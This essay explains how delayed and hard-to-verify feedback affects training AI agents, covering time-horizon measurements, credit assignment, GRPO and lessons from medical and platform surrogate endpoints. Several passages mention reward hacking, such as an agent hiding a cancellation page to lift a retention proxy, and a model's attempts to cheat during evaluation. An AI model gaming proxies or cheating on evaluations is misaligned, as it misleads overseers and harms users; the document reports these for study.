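# Judging long AI projects and research when the results come late

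## What does it mean for feedback on a task to arrive late?

Developers train AI systems largely through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, a person or program marks the attempt, and the training procedure makes behaviour that earned good marks more likely. This works best when the marks are quick and correct, which is harder to achieve for long-horizon tasks. These tasks take a skilled person hours, days or longer, and involve many steps that depend on one another. Companies now also give them to AI agents, which are models that can run code, use tools and take many steps without a person. The feedback delay is the time between finishing a piece of work and learning whether it succeeded.

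The length of a task doesn't determine how late its feedback arrives. Suppose an agent ports a large program from one programming language to another. The work might take an engineer months, but the program's test suite, a collection of small automatic checks on its behaviour, runs within the hour. Another agent might build a software product that its owner will judge by how many customers remain after a year. A laboratory might spend an afternoon choosing a direction for alignment research (research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend), and a decade could pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good.

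### Four separate conditions

The label "hard-to-verify" covers at least four conditions, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. People in the field often speak of hard-to-verify tasks as a single kind. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to sorting all birds into ravens and non-ravens.

The result may simply come late. The port has hardly any delay. The product's result takes a year by design, but the customers can then be counted exactly and cheaply. This kind of delay is mostly a matter of cost, since an owner with enough money and patience can launch the product and wait for the count. A commenter on the LessWrong post treats expensive-to-verify tasks as a separate class and expects AI to take them over much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks.

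Success may also be rare, whatever the delay. Suppose an agent produces a fully working port once in a thousand attempts. If the test suite takes ten minutes, one machine can check all thousand and find the working port in about a week. If a product succeeds once in a thousand launches, finding a success takes something like a thousand launches, each with a year's wait. Waiting longer does not make success more common, but partial credit helps. If one failed port passes nine tests in ten and another passes none, the training procedure can reward the first more, whereas pass-or-fail grading would give both zero.

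Some results remain ambiguous however long one waits. The owner of the product learns how many customers stayed, but not how many would have stayed with another design, or if a rival had not closed in March. A laboratory that backs one research direction for five years never learns what another would have produced in that time, and its experts may still disagree at the end about whether the results matter. The port has a mild form of this problem, because a test suite covers only what someone thought to test.

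Finally, observing the result may do harm. Running the port's tests on an isolated machine hurts nobody, and a failed product costs its investors money. Testing an alignment method directly would mean letting a very capable AI system act where it could cause serious damage and watching whether it does. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, rules out that test, which leaves researchers with indirect measurements.

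An alignment research direction therefore meets all four conditions. The product meets the first three to some degree, and the port meets only the second to any significant degree.

### Verifiers, proxies and fuzzy tasks

A verifier is any procedure, person or model that checks whether an output is right. The port's test suite is one, and so is a senior engineer who reads the code. Developers use the term "verifiable reward" when the verifier is an automatic check, such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer, and its result feeds straight into training.

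How much hangs on the verifier is the subject of an informal rule, "verifier's law", which the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed. The ease of training AI on a task, writes Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes a few seconds;
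- many checks can run at the same time;
- the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- solutions can be ranked as better or worse, beyond a plain right or wrong.

"Proportional" is figurative here, since verifiability has no unit, but the list fits the conditions above rather well. A late result fails on speed, and an unclean one fails on agreement or on closeness to real quality. Ranking can still provide useful feedback on a task where full success is rare. The list omits safety of checking, presumably because it rarely comes up with mathematics problems and ordinary code.

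When the real result is out of reach, people use a proxy, which is something they can measure now that stands in for that result. The owner of the product might count how many customers return in the fourth week. Bowkis and colleagues describe alignment researchers as using honesty evaluations, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal signals, then having to judge what these imply about the system they are worried about. Using a proxy also creates a risk of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure without achieving the intended goal. An agent rewarded for fourth-week customers could learn to make the cancellation page hard to find.

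Developers also choose which part of the work to assess. Under outcome supervision, the agent earns reward only for the final result, such as a finished port that passes every test. Under process supervision, someone rewards or corrects individual steps. For example, an engineer might review each module as the agent translates it. A checkpoint is a point during a project when someone assesses partial work. Process supervision provides earlier feedback, but the reviewer must know what a good step looks like. This is not especially difficult for a port, but in the second month of developing a product that nobody has yet bought, the reviewer has to predict whether a step will help the product succeed.

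How late feedback arrives is separate from how clear the criteria for success are. Bowkis and colleagues, following a 2024 post by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree, as they do about what a research paper implies. Recognising a bus in a photograph counts as fuzzy because nobody can write down exactly what makes the answer right, yet anyone can check it in a second. Customer retention after a year is a crisp measure, but the result comes late.

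A task can have a clear criterion for its final result and still include steps that are hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an agent tries to provoke bad behaviour from another model. The agent has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what happened, and those small decisions affect whether the experiment is valid.

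They reserve the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, not just divided. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A panel of experts asked about the aether in 1880 would have given a quick and confident answer that was wrong.

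### How long a task can AI agents finish?

The standard measure of task length comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when a model completes tasks of that length at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains how this is measured. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times on a task as its length. It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to task length.

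If *t* is the length of a task and *h* the 50% horizon, such a curve can take the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the formula gives one half. For an 80% success rate, (t/h)^b has to equal one quarter, so with *b* = 1 a model with a 50% horizon of twelve hours has an 80% horizon of three.

An agent's time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours and always failed on another third, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each two-hour task. The human times come from people new to the project, such as a freelancer in the first week,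 and someone who knew the code would probably be quicker.

The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. By April 2026, horizons ranged from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee. The uncertainty had also grown. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

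One likely reason is that few long tasks have measured human times. When METR (2026) introduced its current suite in January, only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had them. Cheating adds to the doubt. METR (2026) reported in June that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to cheat.

In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take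 a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. These are second-hand press figures, and the twelve-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is still more reliable, even with its wide interval.

All of this concerns how long tasks are, and almost none of it concerns how late feedback arrives. For the figures up to May, METR used a suite of tasks that a program can score immediately. Witkin emphasizes this in *Against the METR graph*, a critique published in Transformer, and quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. Besides automatic scoring, the list includes having no other agents to work with or compete against, loose limits on resources and light penalties for mistakes. Witkin concludes that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong, since a rise from seconds to hours on one kind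 of task is a real change, but the objection does limit how far the result applies to other work. METR also reports that agents perform substantially worse when its evaluators judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it by algorithm. *benchmarking real work*, another LessWrong post, suggests that benchmarks with too few fuzzy tasks might overestimate what agents can do on long projects.

OpenAI's internal figures point the same way. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of its own research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours. On METR's curve, a model with a horizon of a working week would succeed on more than half of such tasks, whatever the value of *b*. The two sets of tasks differ in many ways, so the gap can't be attributed to verification alone, and Newsroom America notes that people disagree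 about how to interpret it.

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new evaluation for METR's researchers to score. The staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but Newsroom America also reports that newer models had moved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

### The bottleneck that researchers expected

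Before 2023, many alignment researchers expected human evaluation to become the limit on AI training. A leading method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model based on people's preferences between its answers. They thought tasks would grow harder while evaluators' abilities stayed about the same, until models were rewarded for answers that only looked right. In March 2022, Leike published two posts about this on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. One proposed using AI to help human evaluators, so that alignment techniques could extend to hard tasks. The other proposed a "minimal viable product for alignment" from which to bootstrap a solution. In a February 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) again discussed how to scale human feedback, and warned that he had ideas but no solutions.

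Two developments then removed part of the limit. With AI feedback, a model that follows written instructions does some of the comparing that people used to do. With verifiable rewards, a program checks a mathematical answer against the known one, or runs new code against its tests. Because no person has to read either, training on such problems could continue well beyond what human markers had time for. According to Newsroom America's summary, this is why reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, and it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Human marking is therefore largely no longer a bottleneck for the port, but it still is for the product and the research direction, which have no quick check to replace it.

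## What does late feedback cost when an AI agent is trained?

Even the port, with its quick automatic check, gives an agent little to learn from. The agent might take 200 actions, such as reading a file, writing a function or running a command, and learn only whether the tests passed. With so many actions, it is hard to work out which ones led to the result. Delayed feedback is a separate problem because it limits how many results a training procedure can use one after another, and more computing power can't shorten a year of waiting for customers.

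### One result for hundreds of actions

REINFORCE, a method from 1992, underlies much of today's training. The agent makes an attempt and earns a reward *R*, and the training procedure moves the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in the direction

g = (R − b) × [∇ log π(a_1 | s_1) + … + ∇ log π(a_T | s_T)].

Here π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the model gave to action *a_t* in situation *s_t*, and ∇ log π is the parameter change that would make that action more likely. The baseline *b* is the average reward for such attempts. Training makes all *T* actions in an attempt more likely if its reward is above *b*, and less likely if it is below.

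REINFORCE gives every action the same multiplier, R − b, whatever it contributed. Working out how much credit each action deserves for the result is called the credit assignment problem. Suppose the port has a 20% chance of passing at the start, which rises to 90% when the agent fixes a memory error at action 40. If the port passes, it beats the average by 0.8, and REINFORCE applies that 0.8 to all 200 actions. A fair split would give action 40 about 0.7 and leave 0.1 for the others to share. The errors average out over very many attempts, because routine actions turn up in failures too, but running that many attempts at a long task takes a lot of time and compute.

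One remedy is a critic, a second model that estimates the chance of success from any point in the project. Each action is credited with the change in that estimate. According to Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, a critic doubles the memory and computation needed. It also has to judge half-finished work. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, doesn't use a critic. It runs several attempts at the same task and compares each attempt's reward with the average. Mishra and colleagues prove that GRPO still gives every part of an attempt the same credit, including filler.

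Late feedback is a bigger problem in longer attempts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, reports that a hard mathematics answer takes 10,000 to 30,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) or more, while an agent's attempt routinely reaches 100,000 to 500,000, over ten to more than a hundred turns. If the agent fails, a wrong command at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

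Length also adds noise. Suppose a project consists of 100 independent decisions, each a coin toss between a good option and a bad one, and the final score is the number of good choices. Each decision is worth one point, but the other 99 randomly shift the score by about five points (a standard deviation of √99/2). With 10,000 decisions, the random shift is about 50 points, and telling a good choice from a bad one takes about a hundred times as many attempts. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, gives the same rule for reinforcement learning in general: the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Real decisions vary more in importance, and one with a large enough effect, such as deleting the source code, will stand out however long the project is.

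The cleanest way to measure how much an action contributed to the outcome is to restore the project to the moment before the action, try something else and run both versions to the end. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate if the restoration is complete and both versions continue under the same conditions. A developer can do this for a software port by copying the whole machine, though it takes many more runs, but nobody can return a business's customers to the state they were in last year. Without restoration, it may be impossible to tell from the record of what an agent did whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent offers discounts only in weeks when demand is weak, the record doesn't include demand, and the agent meets its sales target every week. The record is then consistent with the discounts having either rescued sales or reduced them.

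Researchers are trying to use the final result alone to better identify which steps deserve credit. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the model summarises its own progress and cites the turns that mattered. The training procedure compares the cited actions in successful and failed attempts at the same task, then gives extra weight to the useful ones. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) instead trains a critic on which attempts succeeded, and reports gains of up to 4.1 percentage points in success rate across five sets of agent tasks. That improvement is modest, and both methods depend on the agent succeeding at least some of the time.

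### When every attempt scores the same

GRPO computes the multiplier for attempt *i* as

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where *r_i* is the reward for that attempt and the mean and standard deviation come from its group. If two of eight ports pass, the mean is 0.25, so each passing port gets about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every multiplier is zero. The same happens if all eight pass. Such a group is silent: the developer has paid for eight attempts and the model does not change.

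Silent groups are common. In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each of 100 simulated household chores eight times, with up to 30 steps per attempt. All eight attempts failed in 25 groups and succeeded in 14, so 39 groups were silent and gave the model nothing to learn from. The share stayed near 40% during training, and generating the attempts took about 95% of the running time. Silent groups also weaken the training signal from the rest of the batch, because the procedure averages over every attempt, including those that contribute zero.

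Zhai and Wang reduce this waste by comparing the eight attempts after ten steps and stopping the group if they have all taken nearly the same actions. Training finished 10.7% sooner, and success on 50 unseen chores rose by 2.5 points. The saving is small because the method misses most groups that fail in eight different ways. Groups in which every attempt fails may also do more harm than the average group that gives no training signal. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of training problems with all-failing groups and the model's performance. Weak models fail more often anyway, so the correlation can't show how much of the lower performance comes from lost training.

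Information theory sets a limit that applies to any method that learns from a pass/fail result. If *p* is the chance of success, the result carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. An expected failure carries much less.

| Chance of success | Most information per attempt | Groups of eight with both a pass and a fail |
|---|---|---|
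| 50% | 1 bit | 99% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 0.8% |

At a 1% success rate, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a success, and the rest give GRPO no training signal. Developers can choose tasks that the model completes about half the time, or replace pass/fail with a score. A score from 0 to 100 could carry up to 6.7 bits, and eight failed ports would rarely all get the same score.

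### What parallel attempts can't repair

Suppose the agent's work and the parameter update take no time, so that only the feedback delay limits training. A year then allows 17,520 successive rounds of training if feedback takes 30 minutes, 26 if it takes two weeks, and one if it takes a year. Zhai and Wang used 60 rounds in their small training run, which would take more than two years with two-week feedback and 60 years with one-year feedback.

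Running attempts in parallel helps within a round. At a 1% success rate, about 300 simultaneous attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, and averaging over more attempts reduces the noise, so the agent may need fewer rounds. This requires only more computation for the port, but for the product it requires 300 launches, each with enough customers.

The extra attempts bring diminishing returns, though. Mishra and colleagues trained a small model on school mathematics and found that the attempts in a group pushed its parameters in about two independent directions, whether the group contained two, four or eight attempts. The model still learned faster with larger groups because they gave better estimates of those directions. The study covered only one model and one kind of problem, and a batch with many different tasks would presumably cover more directions than a single group.

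Running many attempts in parallel can't replace successive rounds of training. Each round changes the model, so the agent then tries things the old version would never have tried and makes new mistakes. A thousand simultaneous launches give a thousand results about the same version of the agent. Staggering the launches doesn't solve this. If the developer launches a product every week, results arrive weekly after the first year, but each reflects the choices of a year-old version of the agent.

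### The argument that long feedback loops would slow AI

This cost once had a large place in forecasts of AI. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI, which she treats as AI that could speed up economic growth about tenfold. Her formula is

training computation = F × H × K·P^α.

*F* is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per second of its own experience. *K·P^α* is the number of separate lessons a model with *P* parameters needs. *H* is the "effective horizon length", the number of seconds of experience in one lesson. More exactly, it is how much data the model must process before it is possible to tell whether a small change made it better or worse.

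*H* multiplies everything else in the formula, so training compute grows in proportion to it. Cotra worked through the example of a 3-billion-parameter model that learns new video games as fast as a person does. With one-hour lessons, training it would take about 2 × 10^25 operations and cost $200 million at her assumed prices. With one-second lessons, it would cost less than $60,000. For transformative AI, her middle estimates were 10^31 operations with short lessons (typically half a minute), 3 × 10^34 with medium ones (about nine hours) and 10^38 with long ones (about a year). She took the long lessons seriously because evolution shaped the human ability to learn over generations that lasted months or years, and transformative AI might need the same ability.

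Some experimental evidence supports treating length as a multiplier. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) varied the horizon in a toy task built from images of handwritten digits. A longer horizon mostly multiplied the training requirement by a constant and hardly changed how fast the requirement grew with model size.

The main reply, which Cotra herself made in some detail, is that skill learned on short tasks carries over to long ones. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic on small numbers can probably apply them to large ones, and the long-range part of a skill may be simple enough to learn from few examples. A typical match in the strategy game Dota lasts about 20 minutes, yet OpenAI's agent reached a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

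The estimate depends heavily on how far skills carry over from short tasks to long ones. In one of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the training data goes to the skills with the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. If the share is 80%, the effective horizon averages 15 minutes. If it is 20%, the average is 4.4 years. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that nobody could measure these quantities well enough to forecast with them, and that applying the formula directly to a long task would overestimate the training required.

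Cotra's headline date, in the 2050s, now looks too late to many forecasters, but that doesn't settle the question about feedback. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes the error mainly to algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at about 30% a year but which was about 200% according to later data. The short and long horizon assumptions roughly cancelled out.

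In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Pre-training provides roughly 3 bits of information per token for most of the training run. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets feedback on whether its answer was right. Ord guesses that an agent on a task of an hour or two writes about a million tokens, so it would get at most one bit per million tokens. He also cites the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who points out that an agent practising on month-long projects would learn a single bit from each.

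Ord says these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. The single bit may also be more useful than most of the information in pre-training, because knowing whether a program works matters more than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's comment online. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning can produce great depth in the areas where developers apply it, but he expects the drawback to be a lack of breadth, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere.

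Measured horizons have grown quickly since both arguments appeared, but this growth is a weaker test of them than it may seem. METR's horizon is the length of task a model can finish, while Cotra's is the length of lesson it needs in training. If short lessons can teach a model to do long projects, METR's horizon can grow while Cotra's stays small. METR put the growth at about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, or roughly elevenfold a year. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on Epoch's data, puts growth in the effective computation available for training, which includes gains from better algorithms, at almost the same factor, 10.7 a year. Developers could therefore just about have trained on the longer tasks even if the computation needed rose in proportion to task length and no skill carried over from shorter tasks. The match is probably a coincidence, because the same growth in computation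 also had to support larger models. Still, rising horizons alone can't show that skill from short tasks carried over to longer ones.

These results do count against any version of the argument in which long tasks soon stop progress. One explanation for the faster growth since 2024, suggested by METR and quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, is that developers began training models as agents, with rewards for the final outcome. If so, direct practice helped. The same post argues that planning, memory and splitting a project into parts are general skills, so each further increase in length should require fewer new ones. Both could be true. The results are also consistent with Ord's prediction, because he expected depth on work like METR's software tasks. Those tasks are scored instantly, so they don't test how a year's delay in feedback would affect training.

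### What recent systems train on

Separating practice from carry-over requires knowing how long the training tasks were, which the leading companies usually don't publish. Published systems give some idea of the length. One software-repair set-up that Zhang cites averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt.

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng, describes the process more fully. NorthCUA is a family of models, the largest with 397 billion parameters, that operate desktop programs and websites through the screen. In a typical task, the agent receives a workbook of invoices and must produce a PDF with the overdue ones highlighted. When the agent stops, a program checks the saved file or the state of the website to determine whether the task is complete.

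NorthCUA's developers use reinforcement learning last. The models first learn from a broad collection of more than four million recorded interface steps, then imitate complete workflows that passed their final checks. Imitation avoids the shortage of information in a pass/fail result, because the model learns from every token of a successful attempt. It doesn't solve credit assignment, because the model also copies any useless or mistaken actions in that attempt. It also can't prepare the agent for situations that its own mistakes create, so the developers follow it with GRPO on fresh attempts. They select tasks on which trial attempts had different outcomes, which avoids many groups where every attempt gets the same result and GRPO has no difference to learn from.

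When the agent never completes a task, the developers save the software's state at a verified milestone and start later attempts from there. If a task has two halves and the agent completes each 10% of the time, it succeeds in 1% of attempts from the beginning and 10% of attempts from the halfway point. Starting halfway therefore raises the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both a pass and a fail from 8% to 57%. The company reports that, in its own evaluations, imitation of long workflows and the final reinforcement learning improved results on desktop and web tasks at all three model sizes.

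*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) finds a similar response across 1,547 papers on long-horizon agents. As a single final result becomes less informative, researchers create signals for the steps along the way. For NorthCUA, a program can check the milestone as easily as the finished file. The product's owner has no such program and would first have to find something in the early weeks that predicts whether customers will stay.

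## How well do early signs predict late results?

Doctors, economists and online platforms have also needed early signs of late results for decades, and they have often been able to check those signs against the final results. They have found that an early sign can correlate well with the final result and still mislead, because a change that improves the sign may not improve the result.

### When a proxy can stand in for the result

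Medical researchers call a proxy for a treatment's final result a surrogate endpoint. In a cancer trial, for example, tumour size might stand in for survival. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the classic definition in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, explains, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true endpoint. If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true result, the main condition is

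P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect, so once you know a patient's surrogate reading, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help you predict the result.

An early sign can improve while the late result gets worse, even if the two are strongly correlated. Suppose 80% of customers who return to a product in the fourth week stay for a year, and 10% of the others do. Under the old design, half of all customers return, so 45% stay. A new design raises the share who return to 60%. If the 80% and 10% still hold, 52% will stay. But suppose the new design gets its extra returns by hiding the cancellation page, and only 60% of returning customers now stay. Then the total falls to 40%. Returning customers are still much more likely to stay than the others, so the product's owner couldn't have detected the problem from the correlation.

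A surrogate is valid only for a particular kind of change. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out that a marker may meet Prentice's conditions for one treatment but not for another. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard. In practice, people usually have to judge how far a surrogate falls short of it.

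### The heart drugs that improved the early sign

Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress those beats would save lives. By March 1989, the researchers had recruited 2,309 patients and, for 1,727 of them, found a drug that suppressed the beats. They randomly assigned those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already shown the improvement doctors were looking for.

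Over an average follow-up of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

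The drugs even increased deaths of the kind they were supposed to prevent. In the preliminary figures, 33 patients on the drugs died from arrhythmia or had a non-fatal cardiac arrest, compared with 9 on placebo. Extra heartbeats did predict death, but the drugs also raised the risk in a way that didn't show up in the count of extra beats.

*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990) reports that an earlier database of more than 3,000 patients on the two drugs showed no sign of this harm. When patients are this ill, doctors can easily attribute extra deaths to the disease unless they have a comparison group. CAST had a comparison group, and it counted deaths rather than irregular heartbeats.

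*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then applied the trial's warning too broadly, to patients with heart conditions the trial hadn't covered. A result from one group of patients may not hold for another, just as a surrogate may not predict the final outcome.

### Combining several early signs

One early outcome rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several. Their method uses an experiment that records who received the treatment and what happened early on, but not the final result. It also uses a separate set of data that records early and final outcomes, but not who received the treatment. The calculation has three steps:

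1. In the separate data, fit a model that predicts the final result from the early outcomes and people's background characteristics. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Use the model to predict the final result for each person in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction for the untreated group from the average for the treated group.

In the simplest case, where the model is linear and assignment is random, the estimated long-term effect is

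γ_1 τ_1 + γ_2 τ_2 + … + γ_k τ_k,

where *τ_j* is the treatment's effect on early outcome *j*, and *γ_j* is how strongly that outcome predicts the final result in the separate data. The data set the weights, so nobody has to decide by feel how much a better test score or an earlier job is worth.

The answer is right only if three assumptions hold. The first, unconfoundedness, is that the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance once the analyst allows for their recorded characteristics, which random assignment guarantees. The second, surrogacy, is Prentice's condition applied to all the early outcomes together. The third, comparability, is that people with the same early record and background have the same distribution of final results in both sets of data. Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't tell from the two sets of data whether these assumptions hold. To find out,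 they have to observe the final result in at least some experiments.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a California programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to estimate this increase from Riverside's early results, without its long-term ones, using data on 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early outcomes relate to later employment.

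| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far | Surrogate index estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After a year and a half, the index was close to the nine-year result. Assuming that the early effect would last gave almost twice the true figure, because the programme's effect faded. That simple estimate took more than six years to come within two standard errors of the true figure.

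The checks on the assumptions were less reassuring. With six quarters of data, surrogacy passed its test, since the programme had no detectable further effect once the analysis accounted for people's early outcomes. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside worked about one percentage point less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record, a difference three times its standard error. This may be because Riverside urged people to take any job they could find and those jobs didn't last as well, but differences between the local economies could also explain it. Without the comparability assumption, the six-quarter data would have been consistent with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4 percentage points.

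Nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough. The one-quarter index was far too low, and researchers could not have told from it how far. Athey and colleagues therefore propose building a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in past studies. Such a library would suit repeated, similar interventions such as job-training programmes. A company that launches hundreds of similar products could also build one.

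### What online platforms have found

Large platforms come closest to having such a library. Each runs more than 10,000 experiments a year in which randomly chosen users see a changed version of the service, and most experiments last only weeks. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared 14-day predictions with 63-day results in 200 tests at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but agreement is easy when a change has no detectable effect. The 14-day predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results would have justified launching.

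*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most had seen few cases in which a change helped in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. The short-run version of the desired outcome, such as this week's active users, was often hard to beat as a predictor. But it could predict poorly for new products and radical changes, so it may be a poor guide for an owner launching something nobody has bought yet.

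The reversals they did find tended to involve content quality, aggressive charging in games, and pricing. In two cases, lower-quality content increased use at first but reduced it later. Facebook removed some of its filters against clickbait and low-quality pages for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube showed "trashy" videos less prominently. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

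Early revenue can help predict long-term revenue, but choosing the policy that maximises it may not improve the long-term result. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared ways of choosing a policy when the goal was revenue over 18 months. After the first month of data, the surrogate index, which used early revenue, gave an estimate of the effect that was indistinguishable from the true one. Choosing the policy that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

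### Do experts agree about good research?

Research directions have no early measure comparable to next year's customer count, so people usually rely on expert judgement. The best evidence on the consistency of that judgement comes from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2014, its programme chairs sent a random tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or about 26%. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common.

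The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of them. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement. A different committee would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since the first experiment, but the process had become no noisier. A simulation in *The Review Lottery* (2026), which studies reviews from another conference, ICLR, reproduces the 2021 disagreement rate.

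Some of this disagreement is harmless. In 48% of the responses to a follow-up survey about the disputed papers, senior reviewers called the paper borderline. If borderline cases count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls to 16%.

The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 of the 882 papers for a talk or other special attention, and the other picked 25. Three papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. This is a problem for people choosing a research direction, because they usually want the best few options, not just acceptable ones.

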